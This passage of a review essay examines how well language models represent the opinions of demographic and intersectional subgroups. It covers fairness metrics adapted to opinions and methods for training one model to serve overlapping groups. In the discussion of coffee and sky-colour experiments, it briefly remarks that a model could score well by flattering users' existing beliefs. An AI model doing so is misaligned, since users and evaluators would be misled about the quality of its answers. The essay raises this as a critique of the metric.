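Rennard and Xypolopoulos found the reverse for GPT-4o-mini, whose simulated groups were more divided than real ones. They measured this with entropy, which here runs from 0 if everyone gives the same answer to 1 if the answers are evenly split. The simulated groups scored 0.13 to 0.17 higher than real groups. About half of the difference disappeared when they excluded refusals, because the simulated people refused to answer far more often than real people did.

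Wang and colleagues collected 100 separate replies and looked at how much they varied, whereas Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked the model to estimate how 1,000 people would answer. A model can predict that a group is divided and still give the group's most common answer every time it answers as a member.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it chose A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to describe the same distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. They also put 20 Pew questions to five personas, 50 times each. For 57% of the 100 persona-question pairs, the model gave the same answer every time. The pooled answers of 100 personas differed from the real results by 46 points on average, while asking once for the whole population's answers reduced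 the difference to 22 points.

The same models can show too little variety or too much, depending on the request. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) compared three models' answers with Turkish survey data. The spread of the models' answers was 40% to 56% of the human spread when they answered as individuals, and 126% to 137% when they estimated the whole distribution. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found a similar contrast in three other models. It also found that on 37% of questions, the most common answer in a model's estimate differed from the one the model would choose itself.

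Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that models flatten differences between groups but not within them. This conclusion is too broad because they measure variety only from estimated distributions. In recent work, when models answer as one persona at a time, their answers are still far too uniform. Such answers retained only about 24% of the real spread of opinion in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), and in the housing study, Qwen's answers typically had about a tenth of the human variance within a subgroup.

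The 2023 experiment also doesn't show which differences are missing. A set of 100 replies that a model writes as "women" could lack variety because the model makes Black and white women sound alike, or because it gives too little variety among women of any race. Wang and colleagues raise the first possibility when they discuss intersectionality, but their measures of variety can't distinguish it from the second. The test of combined identities addresses the first possibility more directly, and in that test the models lost differences that exist between real subgroups.

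A simulated population could have the right share of people who oppose abortion and the right share who favour gun control, but the wrong number who hold both views. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tested for this by measuring how far each real person's full set of answers was from the nearest simulated set. In its main tests on two US surveys, all six models did worse than a program that drew each answer at random from the real percentages, independently of the others.

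## Which fairness metrics still work when the thing measured is a value?

Researchers designed most fairness metrics for programs that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, or that do recognition tasks with correct answers, such as identifying a face. An audit of values tests whether a model's answers match what the members of a group really think. Statistical parity is unsuitable for this, and the other metrics work differently.

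### Equal answers from groups that disagree

Statistical parity requires equal rates of an outcome across groups. Whenever groups disagree, it conflicts with fidelity, meaning closeness to a group's real answers. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a gun law, and a model given a person's party predicts 55% support for both. The model satisfies parity but is 25 points off for each party. If it instead predicted 80% and 30%, it would match both parties' real answers but violate parity by 50 points.

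*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers for different countries with those countries' real scores on six cultural dimensions. The models' answers for all the countries clustered near the middle of the scale on nearly every dimension, while the real scores looked markedly different. The paper concluded that distance from the real scores was not a sufficient test. A country near the global average will look well represented by a model that gives every country the same answer.

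Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, object more generally to the idea that a fair model treats all groups identically. The US military draft, for example, applies to men but not women, and a model that ignores this is wrong. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that recognising real differences between groups is a separate dimension of fairness. Existing methods of reducing bias could make models worse at recognising these differences.

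A model can also exaggerate differences, as Claude did when it made the voting gap between men and women about three times its real size. An auditor can check for both mistakes by dividing the gap between two groups in the model's answers by the gap in their real answers. The result is 0 if the model gives both groups the same answer, 1 if the gap is the right size, and more than 1 if the model exaggerates it. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups barely differ, because a model that shows a large difference there is reproducing a stereotype.

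A model can get the gap between two groups right and still be wrong about both. If true support is 80% among Democrats and 30% among Republicans, a model that predicts 60% and 10% has the right 50-point gap but is 20 points too low for each group. Like statistical parity, differential fairness and New York City's impact ratios compare groups only with one another, so they have the same weakness when the outcome is an opinion.

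### From error rates to distances

The error rate generalizes to the distance between the distribution of a model's answers and the distribution of a group's actual answers. Total variation distance is a natural choice because it includes the error rate as a special case. If a question has one correct answer, the distance is the total probability the model gives to the wrong ones, so a model that gives 70% probability to the correct label for a face has a distance of 0.3. The same formula works when members of a group disagree and no answer is correct for all of them.

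Measuring distances instead of error rates loses some information. False positives have no counterpart, because there is no right answer. A distance of 20 points also doesn't show whether the model overstated or understated a group's support. On a yes-or-no question, an auditor can show this by keeping the plus or minus sign of the difference.

A model's predicted distribution can be close to a subgroup's and still omit an opinion that some members hold. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a subgroup divides 70/20/10 over three answers and a model predicts 70/30/0. The distance is only 10 points, but the model predicts that nobody gives an answer that one person in ten gave. An auditor can detect this with the ratio used in differential fairness by comparing the model's share for each answer with the group's share, instead of comparing groups with one another. The ratio for the third answer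 is then 10% to 0%, which exceeds any limit.

The best distance also depends on the question. Jo used the Wasserstein distance for opinion polls, whose answers have an order, but switched to total variation for questions from the game show *Family Feud*. When people are asked to name something people read other than books, for example, answers such as "magazines" and "road signs" have no order.

### The worst group and the smallest group

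Worst-group error becomes the largest distance among the groups examined. The noise floor is higher for subgroups with few survey respondents, so an auditor has to allow for it before deciding which group the model represents worst.

Subgroup fairness also works for values if the auditor multiplies each group's distance by the group's share of the population, but it is still biased against small groups. A model that is off by 50 percentage points for a group that makes up 1.5% of the population has a weighted distance of 0.0075, so it passes at a tolerance of 0.01.

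Comparing a model with the whole population has the same effect, even if the auditor never chooses a weight. The population's answers are an average of its groups' answers, weighted by size. A model that completely misrepresented a group making up 2% of the population, but was right about everyone else, would still be within 2 percentage points of the population's answers.

An auditor who removes the weight should report a margin of error for each group, because the distances for small groups are the least certain.

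### Calibration against what people answered

Multicalibration can still be used for a question about abortion, which has no correct answer, by checking predictions against people's recorded survey answers. If a model gives some members of a group a 70% chance of agreeing with a statement, about 70% of those people should have agreed.

Pooling questions can make this test too easy to pass. Suppose a model gives women a 60% chance of agreeing with each of two statements, but 80% of them agree with the first and 40% with the second. The average is 60%, so the model is calibrated for women across the two statements even though it is off by 20 points on each. An auditor can prevent this by checking each group on each question separately.

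Foulds and colleagues consider multicalibration a weak form of protection because it concerns the reliability of estimates, not who receives a benefit. This objection is weaker for a simulated survey, where a reliable estimate of people's opinions is the benefit. It still applies if someone uses the estimates to decide, for example, which neighbourhoods should get new housing.

### Two ways to hide a 20-point error

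All of these metrics depend on which groups the auditor examines. The table shows two invented questions about whether people approve of a policy, each put to four subgroups of equal size. The model predicts 60% approval for every subgroup on the first question and 50% on the second.

| Group | First question: real approval | Model's error | Second question: real approval | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
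| Black women | 80% | 20 | 70% | 20 |
| Black men | 40% | 20 | 50% | 0 |
| White women | 40% | 20 | 50% | 0 |
| White men | 80% | 20 | 30% | 20 |
| All women | 60% | 0 | 60% | 10 |
| All men | 60% | 0 | 40% | 10 |
| All Black respondents | 60% | 0 | 60% | 10 |
| All white respondents | 60% | 0 | 40% | 10 |

On the first question, the model is exactly right about women, men, Black respondents and white respondents, and perfectly calibrated for each group, but it is 20 points wrong about every combination of race and gender. The errors for Black women and white women cancel out in the average for women, which is fairness gerrymandering applied to opinions.

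Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, give a formula for the interaction in cases like this. With approval as the outcome, it is

Black women − white women − Black men + white men.

For the first question, this is 80 − 40 − 40 + 80 = 80 points. Women and men approve at the same rate overall, as do Black and white respondents, so the subgroup differences are purely an interaction.

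For the second question, the formula gives 70 − 50 − 50 + 30 = 0. Women and Black respondents are each 10 points above the overall rate of 50%, and Black women are 20 points above it, so the differences add. An auditor who checked one attribute at a time would report a largest error of 10 points, but the model is off by 20 points for Black women and for white men. A single-attribute audit can therefore understate the worst error even when race and gender do not interact.

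The second question is probably more realistic, because opinions in large surveys are close to additive. Additive effects can also move a subgroup away from the average when its attributes affect different things. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety, and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, than a Hindu man. If the effects add, the model's ratings for a Muslim woman are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from those for a Hindu man, which is further than either attribute alone would move them.

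Rahul and colleagues proved that if two attributes have equally large effects, the subgroup that combines them is further from the average than either single-attribute group unless the effects point in directions more than 120 degrees apart. They also built 500 artificial data sets from a model's personality ratings of invented Indian people, keeping the effect of each attribute but removing every interaction. Between 75% and 90% of the subgroups were still further from the average than either of their single-attribute groups, depending on how the researchers summarised the ratings.

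Rahul and colleagues draw a different lesson from this because they want to detect interactions. Many audits call a result intersectional whenever a subgroup fares worse than each of its single-attribute groups. On artificial data with no interactions, a standard version of that test wrongly flagged an average of about 66 of 738 subgroups. Rahul and colleagues instead compare each subgroup with the sum of its attributes' effects, and their method wrongly flagged an average of 0.09 subgroups. On real ratings from 13 models, it flagged 3.0% of subgroups, compared with 7.1% for the standard test.

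An auditor of values has to decide whether to look for additive bias or interactions. Kanubala and Valera tested several metrics, including subgroup fairness and differential fairness, on artificial loan data and found that the metrics responded more strongly to additive bias than to interactions. They consider this a failure to measure intersectionality. But a metric that ignored additive bias would be less useful to someone who wants to know which people a model represents worst.

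Whether an interaction exists also depends on the scale. Suppose 50% of white men approve of a policy, as do 70% of Black men and 70% of white women. Adding the two 20-point differences predicts 90% approval among Black women. Multiplying odds, the method behind the odds ratios in the chatbot safety study, predicts 84%. If 84% of Black women approve, there is an interaction of −6 points on the percentage-point scale and none on the odds scale. A model that predicts 60% approval among Black women is off by 24 points whichever scale is used to test for an interaction.

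### Testing a default answer

A default answer is the same for everyone, so it always satisfies statistical parity and a parity test is useless. If the groups disagree, the default can't match all of them. When two groups' real answers are 40 points apart, a single answer must be at least 20 points from one of them. Both answers in the table are at this limit, and any other default would have a larger worst-group error.

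A large error in a default answer may therefore reflect disagreement among people more than a fault in the model. The auditor should report this error alongside the smallest worst-group error that any single answer could achieve. If the model answered 65% on the second question, it would be 35 points off for white men, which is 15 points more than necessary. Comparing how far the default is from each group's views also shows whose views it favours. OpenAI's early models, for example, were found to lean towards the views of liberal and well-educated people.

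The best default depends on how the auditor combines the groups' errors. Suppose one group is 60% of the population and the other is 40%. If 40% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller group approve of a policy, overall approval is 56%.

| Default answer | Error for larger group | Error for smaller group | Average error, weighted by size | Distance from whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
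| 40% | 0 | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| 56% | 16 | 24 | 19.2 | 0 |
| 60% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 |

The first answer has the lowest weighted average error because it matches the larger group and ignores the smaller one. The second matches the population, and the third has the lowest worst-group error. *Beyond base metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) examines these rules for combining subgroup results and finds that they can give conflicting verdicts on fairness. It argues that auditors should justify their choice of rule, because that choice depends on what they think fairness requires.

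### Testing a steered answer

A model can avoid these compromises if it has some information about the user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, imagine two equally common types of user, each valuing only a different one of two possible responses. Any fixed mixture of the responses gives users half of the possible benefit on average. A model that can distinguish the two types can give every user the full benefit.

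A steered answer can therefore match every group, and any distance from a group beyond sampling noise is an error. Multicalibration is also most useful for steered models, because they can give different probabilities to different people in the same group. A default answer gives everyone the same probability, so on a single question calibration adds no information beyond the distance.

The auditor still needs the default answer for comparison. Wu and Bodhwani measure the benefit of steering towards group *g* as

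Δ = D(default answer, group's real answers) − D(steered answer, group's real answers),

where D is the chosen distance. A positive result means that steering brought the model closer to the group. On the second question in the first table, the default of 50% is 20 points from Black women's real approval of 70%. If steering moves the answer to 70%, the benefit is 20 points. If it moves the answer to 95%, the model has responded strongly to the persona but is now 25 points too high, so the benefit is −5. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend rewording the persona to check that the improvement doesn't depend on one phrase.

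Interactions matter more for steered answers than for default ones because interactions determine whether accurate answers for single-attribute groups are enough. On the second question, a model that knows the rates for women and for Black people can start from the average, add each group's difference from it, and correctly predict 70% for Black women. If the model uses only one identity, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos found models usually do, it will answer 60%, which is 10 points too low.

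On the first question, women and Black people each approve at the overall rate of 60%. Adding their differences from that rate, both zero, predicts 60% approval among Black women, but the real figure is 80%. The model could be perfect for every single-attribute persona and combine identities perfectly, yet be wrong about what Black women think. Only data about Black women would reveal the error.

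### A survey answer is not a label

Even the best distance metric depends on the quality of the survey behind it. A survey answer records what someone chose from a short list, given a particular wording on a particular day, so people can reasonably dispute whether it captures what they value. The people in *Gender Shades*, by contrast, could in principle confirm whether a program had labelled them correctly.

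The people who write a survey decide which opinions respondents can express. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* notes that the World Values Survey grew out of a European project, and that its questions and their interpretation reflect Western assumptions. Translation and differences in interviewing can also produce apparent disagreements between countries. If a question makes little sense to a subgroup, a model that matches the subgroup's answers reproduces its confusion along with any real opinions.

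A model can also predict a group's answers correctly but get its reasons wrong. Two groups could oppose a housing plan at the same rate, one because it would change the neighbourhood and the other because the rents would still be too high. A model could predict both rates perfectly and attribute each group's reasons to the other. Wu and Bodhwani say a claim to represent people's reasons needs separate evidence about those reasons.

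### The format can matter more than the country

The model's side of the comparison is unstable too. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 international survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without changing the meaning of the questions, they reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number.

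Changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of 0.114 is about as large as the 10-point errors for single-attribute groups in the second example, so an auditor who tried only one format could easily mistake the format's effect for a lean towards some group.

The models also varied in their preferences when they evaluated cover letters written to reflect different cultural values. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. Prompting a model to answer as someone from a particular country didn't solve the problem. With a standard prompt, models' answers were on average about six times as far from real countries' answers as those countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio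 to about two.

In a separate test, Khan and colleagues examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Asked to compare lives in 11 countries without a neutral option, the model ranked some countries above others, but it chose "no preference" every time once that option was added. Sainath's rankings of race and gender groups also came from choices between two groups, so a neutral option might change them too.

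A narrow set of questions can also mislead an auditor. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by their scores on all six cultural dimensions, then by their scores on fewer. With only a few dimensions, the groupings matched the full one little better than chance, whether the scores came from people or models. A model that matches a group's views on family life may therefore be far from the group's views on authority.

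The five models are old, and Khan and colleagues don't conclude that these evaluations are worthless. They recommend that researchers publish their plans before testing and look for changes that would overturn their results. In a subgroup audit, this could mean asking every question in several formats and treating the spread of answers as part of the noise floor. If a gap between subgroups reverses when the options change order, it is weak evidence about whose values the model reflects.

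### Opinions that go together

Distance metrics usually compare answers one question at a time, so they can miss connections between opinions, such as a tendency for people who value family highly to want more respect for authority.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested for this with 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives and people from four countries or regions. It compared two ways of steering Phi-3, a small model. One was persona prompting, and the other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model trained on Reddit posts by members of each group.

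The researchers calculated each group's average answer to every question with ordered answers. For each pair of questions, they then measured whether groups with a higher average on one also had a higher average on the other. This gave them about 15,000 correlations for real people and as many for each steered model. They then measured how closely the two sets matched, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

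| Answers compared with the real survey | Match between sets of correlations |
|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 |
| Survey answers with the connections scrambled | about 0 |
| One random half of the survey against the other half | 0.999 |

OpinionGPT was closer to real answers than persona prompting for eight of the ten groups when the researchers checked one question at a time, but it was worse at reproducing how answers to different questions were related. An audit that measured only the distance on each question would have ranked OpinionGPT higher. Another sample of the same people scored 0.999 on these relationships and neither method came close, so sampling noise can't explain the failure. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, persona prompting's score rose to 0.24 and OpinionGPT's fell to about zero.

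These correlations show whether groups that care more about family also care more about authority, but not whether the same people hold both views. Each correlation also comes from only ten group averages, some of which overlap because a German woman, for example, counts in more than one group. The researchers acknowledge that their groups leave out combinations of attributes. Phi-3 is also far less capable than current models.

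The method works only for steered models, because a model's default answer is the same for every group. Using it on intersectional subgroups would give more averages to correlate, but each average would come from fewer respondents and be less certain.

### Opinions a model should not adopt

A face label is either correct or incorrect, so a more accurate program is better at its task, but a model that matches a group's opinions more closely doesn't always give better answers. If 60% of a subgroup believes that a landlord should be free to refuse tenants of another religion, a model that gives this answer 60% of the time gets the best possible score, a distance of zero from the subgroup's opinions.

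Whether that is a success depends on the model's task. A researcher simulating a survey needs the model to reproduce the 60%, however unpleasant the opinion is, but a person asking the same model for advice about a tenant does not. In their work on difference awareness, Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between descriptive tests, which concern facts about groups, and normative tests, which concern values. Asking what a subgroup believes is descriptive, while asking what a model should recommend is normative.

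Worst-group error needs care for this reason. In face recognition, improving results for the worst-served group harms nobody if other groups' results don't get worse. With opinions, a group may be furthest from a model's default answer because the developer deliberately excluded a view that most of its members hold. Reducing that distance would then pull the default towards the excluded view. It could also override group members who disagree with that view, such as the 40% who would protect tenants of other religions.

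Wu and Bodhwani advise developers to separate measuring opinions from deciding how to act on them. For example, a tool for public debate might give extra space to a neglected argument, while a simulated poll should show how rare that argument is. The debate tool would score badly on distance from the population's opinions, but only because its designers built it for a different purpose.

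## Can one model be trained to serve overlapping groups?

An audit can find a group whose views a model represents badly, but correcting this usually means changing how developers train the model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters whose judgements the training uses. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five chatbot responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. The responses came from a model without safety training, which answered questions about gender, many of them provocative. Sometimes the model was also given an instruction, such as to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy.

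### Training on one group's ratings

The groups rated the same responses somewhat differently. The paper reports that men found them 18% less toxic than women did, where 18% is the difference in odds. For example, if half of the women would call a response toxic, about 45% of the men would.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven small models on the ratings of one group at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware responses 4.9 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on white participants' ratings did so 4.6 points more often than models trained on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

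These results show that a model learns differences between groups of raters, but not that it serves any group better, because GPT-4o-mini judged every model by the same standard. Black participants were more likely than white participants to find the original responses emotionally aware, so a model that learned Black participants' judgement perfectly could score lower as a result.

Some design choices mattered more than whose ratings the researchers used. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. The table shows how much toxicity fell with each way of handling disagreement when the researchers trained on everyone's ratings.

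| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each response | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Switching from the majority's rating to every rating lowered toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Keeping every rating gives a model about three times as many judgements to learn from, but this can't fully explain the improvement, because averaging keeps only one number per response and did almost as well. Majority voting probably did badly because three people using a five-point scale often have no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. Using only unanimous ratings had the further disadvantage that there were few of them.

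The study compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and white with Black participants, but it didn't test combinations of these attributes, and its statistical analysis of the ratings had no interaction terms. Only 138 participants were Black. If half of them were women, Black women supplied about 345 toxicity ratings, which is little data for training a model.

### What distortion measures

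Brodkey and colleagues developed a method for serving many overlapping groups with one model. It aims for a guarantee that holds for every group in a list, not just for the population as a whole. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, which shares the co-author Aaron Roth, has a similar aim.

Their measure is distortion. For a given group, it is

distortion = best average benefit from any fixed policy / average benefit from the model.

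A fixed policy gives everyone the same response, or the same random mix of responses. In the earlier example of the college assistant, an answer that mentions the Pell Grant is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 units on average, and one that omits it is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Omitting it therefore has a distortion of 2 / 0.8 = 2.5. For the well-off alone, the distortion is 1, so no fixed policy would serve them better. For the poorer students it is infinite, because they get no value from an answer that omits the grant.

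A model that gives different people different responses can beat every fixed policy, and its distortion is then below 1.

### Why the groups can't be solved separately

If the groups didn't overlap, a developer could find the best mix of responses for each group and give it to that group's members. But a Black woman over 50 belongs to several groups, and she can receive only one mix even though the best mixes for women, for Black users and for people over 50 may all differ.

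The developer could instead train a separate model for every combination of memberships. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so with 100,000 users, each model would have data from an average of about 98 people.

### One specialist for each group

Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm keeps a specialist for each group on the list, which is a mix of responses with a weight attached. When a user arrives, the algorithm combines the specialists for all her groups, according to their weights, into the mix it would serve her. It then shows her two responses, and she picks the one she prefers.

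Suppose the list contains women and people over 50, and the user is a 60-year-old woman. There are two possible responses, A and B, and she prefers A.

| | Weight | Share of A | Share of B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for women | 2 | 70% | 30% | +0.10 |
| Specialist for people over 50 | 1 | 40% | 60% | −0.20 |
| Combined mix | | 60% | 40% | 0 |

Each specialist's score is how often its response would beat one drawn from the combined mix, minus how often it would lose. For the women's specialist, this is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10. That specialist gains weight and the other loses weight. Both specialists also shift their mixes towards A. The algorithm repeats this with each new user, taking smaller steps for a group as evidence about it accumulates. The finished model averages the mixes from all the rounds.

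A specialist that consistently outperforms the combined mix gains weight until the mix resembles it, so no group's specialist can keep performing much better than the mix the group's members receive. In the game between a learner and an auditor, the auditor had to search a huge family of groups for the worst violation. Here the developer lists the groups beforehand, so no search is needed, but the algorithm has to update a specialist for each of a user's groups after every comparison.

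### What the guarantee promises

The researchers proved that, with high probability, no fixed policy would beat the model in any listed group by more than a small margin. The margin is the share of comparisons the fixed policy would win minus the share it would lose. Leaving out a smaller term, the limit on it is

8 × √(R × H / (T × p)).

*T* is the total number of comparisons and *p* is the group's share of users, so *T* × *p* is roughly the number of group members who took part. *R* depends on the number of responses, and *H* grows with the logarithm of the number of groups.

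Adding groups therefore requires little extra data. With four possible responses and 95% certainty, going from 10 groups to 1,000 raises the amount needed by a factor of about 1.8. But reaching the same precision for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about 100 times as much total data as for the whole population.

With 10 groups, the formula requires about 230,000 comparisons to keep the margin for the whole population to 10 points, the difference between winning 55% and losing 45%. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, it requires about 23 million. Both figures are for a single question to the model. Worst-case formulas usually overestimate, so a developer might need far fewer comparisons in practice.

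A limit on lost comparisons does not translate directly into a limit on lost benefit, because a comparison shows which response someone prefers but not by how much. With enough data, the guaranteed limit on every listed group's distortion approaches

(β / 2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1).

The number β describes how reliably people choose the response that benefits them more. The limit is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.07 when it is 4, and 5 when it is 10. More reliable choices give a weaker guarantee because they show less about how strong a preference is. Someone who only slightly prefers A will sometimes pick B by mistake, but someone who never makes mistakes will always pick A, whether they care a little or a lot. The researchers also showed that no algorithm can guarantee a lower limit in the worst case.

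The guarantee is much better for groups whose members want the same thing. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the developer allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The evidence on raters suggests that few demographic groups agree this closely, even when their members share several attributes.

Groups can also benefit unequally from a model with low distortion. If one group agrees on everything and another is deeply divided, a model could have a distortion of 1 for both while the first gets three times the benefit of the second. Some earlier methods instead train a model to reduce the largest loss among the groups. Brodkey and colleagues object that this can neglect a group whose loss is below the largest but well above the lowest achievable for that group.

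### Combinations missing from the list

The guarantee covers a combination of attributes only if the developer put that combination on the list. Suppose most women prefer response A and so do most Black users, but most Black women prefer B. If the list includes only women and Black users as separate groups, both specialists will favour A and a Black woman will receive mainly A. The averages for women and for Black users may still look good, because Black women are a minority of each group.

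Serving one group well can also improve the figures for two larger groups that both include it. Brodkey and colleagues give an example that works like this. Three equally large sets of users, white women, Black women and Black men, would all benefit from A and get nothing from B, but the model gives A only to Black women. Women as a group and Black users as a group each get half of the possible benefit, a distortion of 2. The users as a whole get only a third, a distortion of 3.

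The developer can add Black women to the list, which hardly changes what the other groups need. They could also add all 1,024 combinations of ten binary attributes, but if these subgroups were equally large, each would be only about 0.1% of users, so collecting enough data on each would take about 1,000 times the total data. The algorithm trains one model instead of 1,024, but it still needs enough people in each subgroup.

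### Coffee and the colour of the sky

The first experiment used ratings of four coffees from a public tasting event. After the researchers set aside a sample for choosing the groups, 3,369 people remained, each of whom had scored every coffee from 1 to 5. The algorithm received only which of two coffees each person had rated higher. The researchers then calculated distortion using the full ratings of people outside the training data.

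They compared the algorithm with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for one mix that no other mix would beat across the whole population.

| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Specialists for each group | 1.08 |
| Same algorithm, one group containing everyone | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |
| Each coffee equally often, no training | 1.12 |

A distortion of 1.08 means that the worst-served group got about 93% of the benefit that the best fixed mix would have given it, compared with about 78% under Nash learning. Training one mix for everybody was worse for that group than handing out coffee at random. The mix had moved towards coffees that were popular overall but that several of the groups liked less. Distortion for the whole population was also slightly lower with the specialists than under Nash learning.

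Besides the whole population, the groups were people aged 45 and over, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. These groups overlap, but each is defined by a single attribute, so the experiment didn't test whether the method protects groups defined by a combination of attributes. The researchers also chose some of the groups because their tastes differed from the population's, which gives a group-based method more room to help.

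In the second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas that combined age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. As each persona, it rated six answers to why the sky is blue, two of them false. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 with specialists and 1.36 with Nash learning. Although each persona combined four attributes, the researchers again scored groups defined by a single attribute. Models often drop part of a persona, so their ratings are weak evidence of how real people with those attributes would differ.

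The coffee ratings are better evidence, because they come from people who really disagree. But a coffee affects only the person who drinks it, who knows best whether they liked it. An answer about immigration or abortion concerns other people too. Users may also give the highest ratings to answers that repeat what they already believe, so a model could achieve low distortion by flattering them.

Distortion also treats a rating of 4 as the same benefit whoever gives it, although groups of raters can use a scale differently. It also depends on which rating counts as no benefit. If a group's best coffee averages 4 and the group receives one that averages 3, distortion is 1.5 when a rating of 1 counts as no benefit, but would be 1.33 if the scale started from 0. Brodkey and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. They also acknowledge that picking one of four coffees is far simpler than writing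 an answer to any question a user might ask.

### Learning disagreement without naming groups

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) avoid using demographic groups in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They argue that people's preferences change with context, that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that finely divided groups have too little data.

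One approach is to train several reward models and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the combined weight of the reward models that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Three reward models with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% match this split if the first and third prefer A. A single reward model that sides with the majority would be off by 30 points.

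Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, so Halpern and colleagues build an approximate one in steps. They train the first reward model on the shares of people who preferred each answer, train the next on whatever the first got wrong, and readjust the weights each time. On four preference datasets, sets of two to four reward models were better calibrated than any single model that always picks one answer could be. The improvement levelled off at about six models.

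A developer can then use each reward model to train a separate version of the language model. The developer could show users answers from several versions, let them pick a version, or choose one at random in proportion to the weights.

This approach can't show which people each version represents. If half of the raters prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, the shares aren't enough to tell whether the same people prefer A and C. Many populations would produce identical data, so the true groups can't be recovered from it. A set of reward models could match every share even if none of them fits the combination of views common among Black women.

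Calibration also does little to protect small minorities. Halpern and colleagues proved that a developer can remove reward models that differ sharply from the population without harming calibration much, and they present this as a safeguard against extreme views. But removing a reward model with a weight of 2% changes the predicted share for any pair of answers by at most 2 points, whether that model represents extremists or a religious minority with unusual but reasonable views. As in subgroup fairness, a small group's weight limits how much its treatment can affect the score.

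### Building a population from personas

Other researchers leave the model as it is and assemble a population for each question. In *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the system starts with a survey question and a country. It always uses age and gender, and a language model decides whether education, religion and ethnicity are also relevant. The system lists every combination of the selected attributes and removes those that a language model considers implausible. For each remaining combination, it writes a persona and several perspectives that such a person might have. It averages the answers from these perspectives within each combination, then across combinations.

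On questions from international surveys, this method came closer to real opinion than an earlier one that combines models trained on texts from different communities. The gap was 8.4% to 26.4% smaller, depending on the model and the set of questions.

Wu and colleagues also compared the simulated subgroups with real respondents who had the same combination of attributes, which few studies of this kind do. They could do this for 79% of the subgroups. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the average distance was 0.27 for subgroups and 0.21 for whole countries. Some of the difference is sampling noise, but errors in different subgroups also cancel out in a national average. Writing several perspectives for each subgroup, instead of one, reduced the subgroup distance from 0.38 to 0.27.

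The system has no direct figures for how common each combination is, so it multiplies the separate shares. If 20% of a country is over 60 and 30% is Catholic, it assumes that 6% are Catholics over 60. The true figure would be higher in a country where young people have left the church. Giving every combination equal weight produced slightly more accurate results overall than using these estimated sizes, apparently because the model made larger errors for the larger groups. Equal weighting is therefore a way to limit the model's errors, and Wu and colleagues warn against treating it as a general rule of fairness.

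They also acknowledge that the plausibility check can remove real minorities. If a language model rates a combination of religion and ethnicity as too unlikely, the system excludes people with that combination before it simulates any of their opinions. The personas may also reproduce stereotypes.

### Knowing who the user is

Unlike a simulated survey, Brodkey and colleagues' method needs information about each user, during training and whenever the model answers. They point out that chatbots with user accounts already have some of this information from settings, custom instructions and remembered conversations.

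Demographic details are often missing, as they were for some applicants in most of New York City's hiring audits. In the coffee study, people who hadn't stated their gender could not be counted in the group for women. A chatbot user who kept her religion private would fall outside any group defined by religion and would receive the mix for her remaining groups. Users would have to disclose more to benefit from more specific groups. A group for Black women over 50, for example, would require a user to reveal her race, gender and age.

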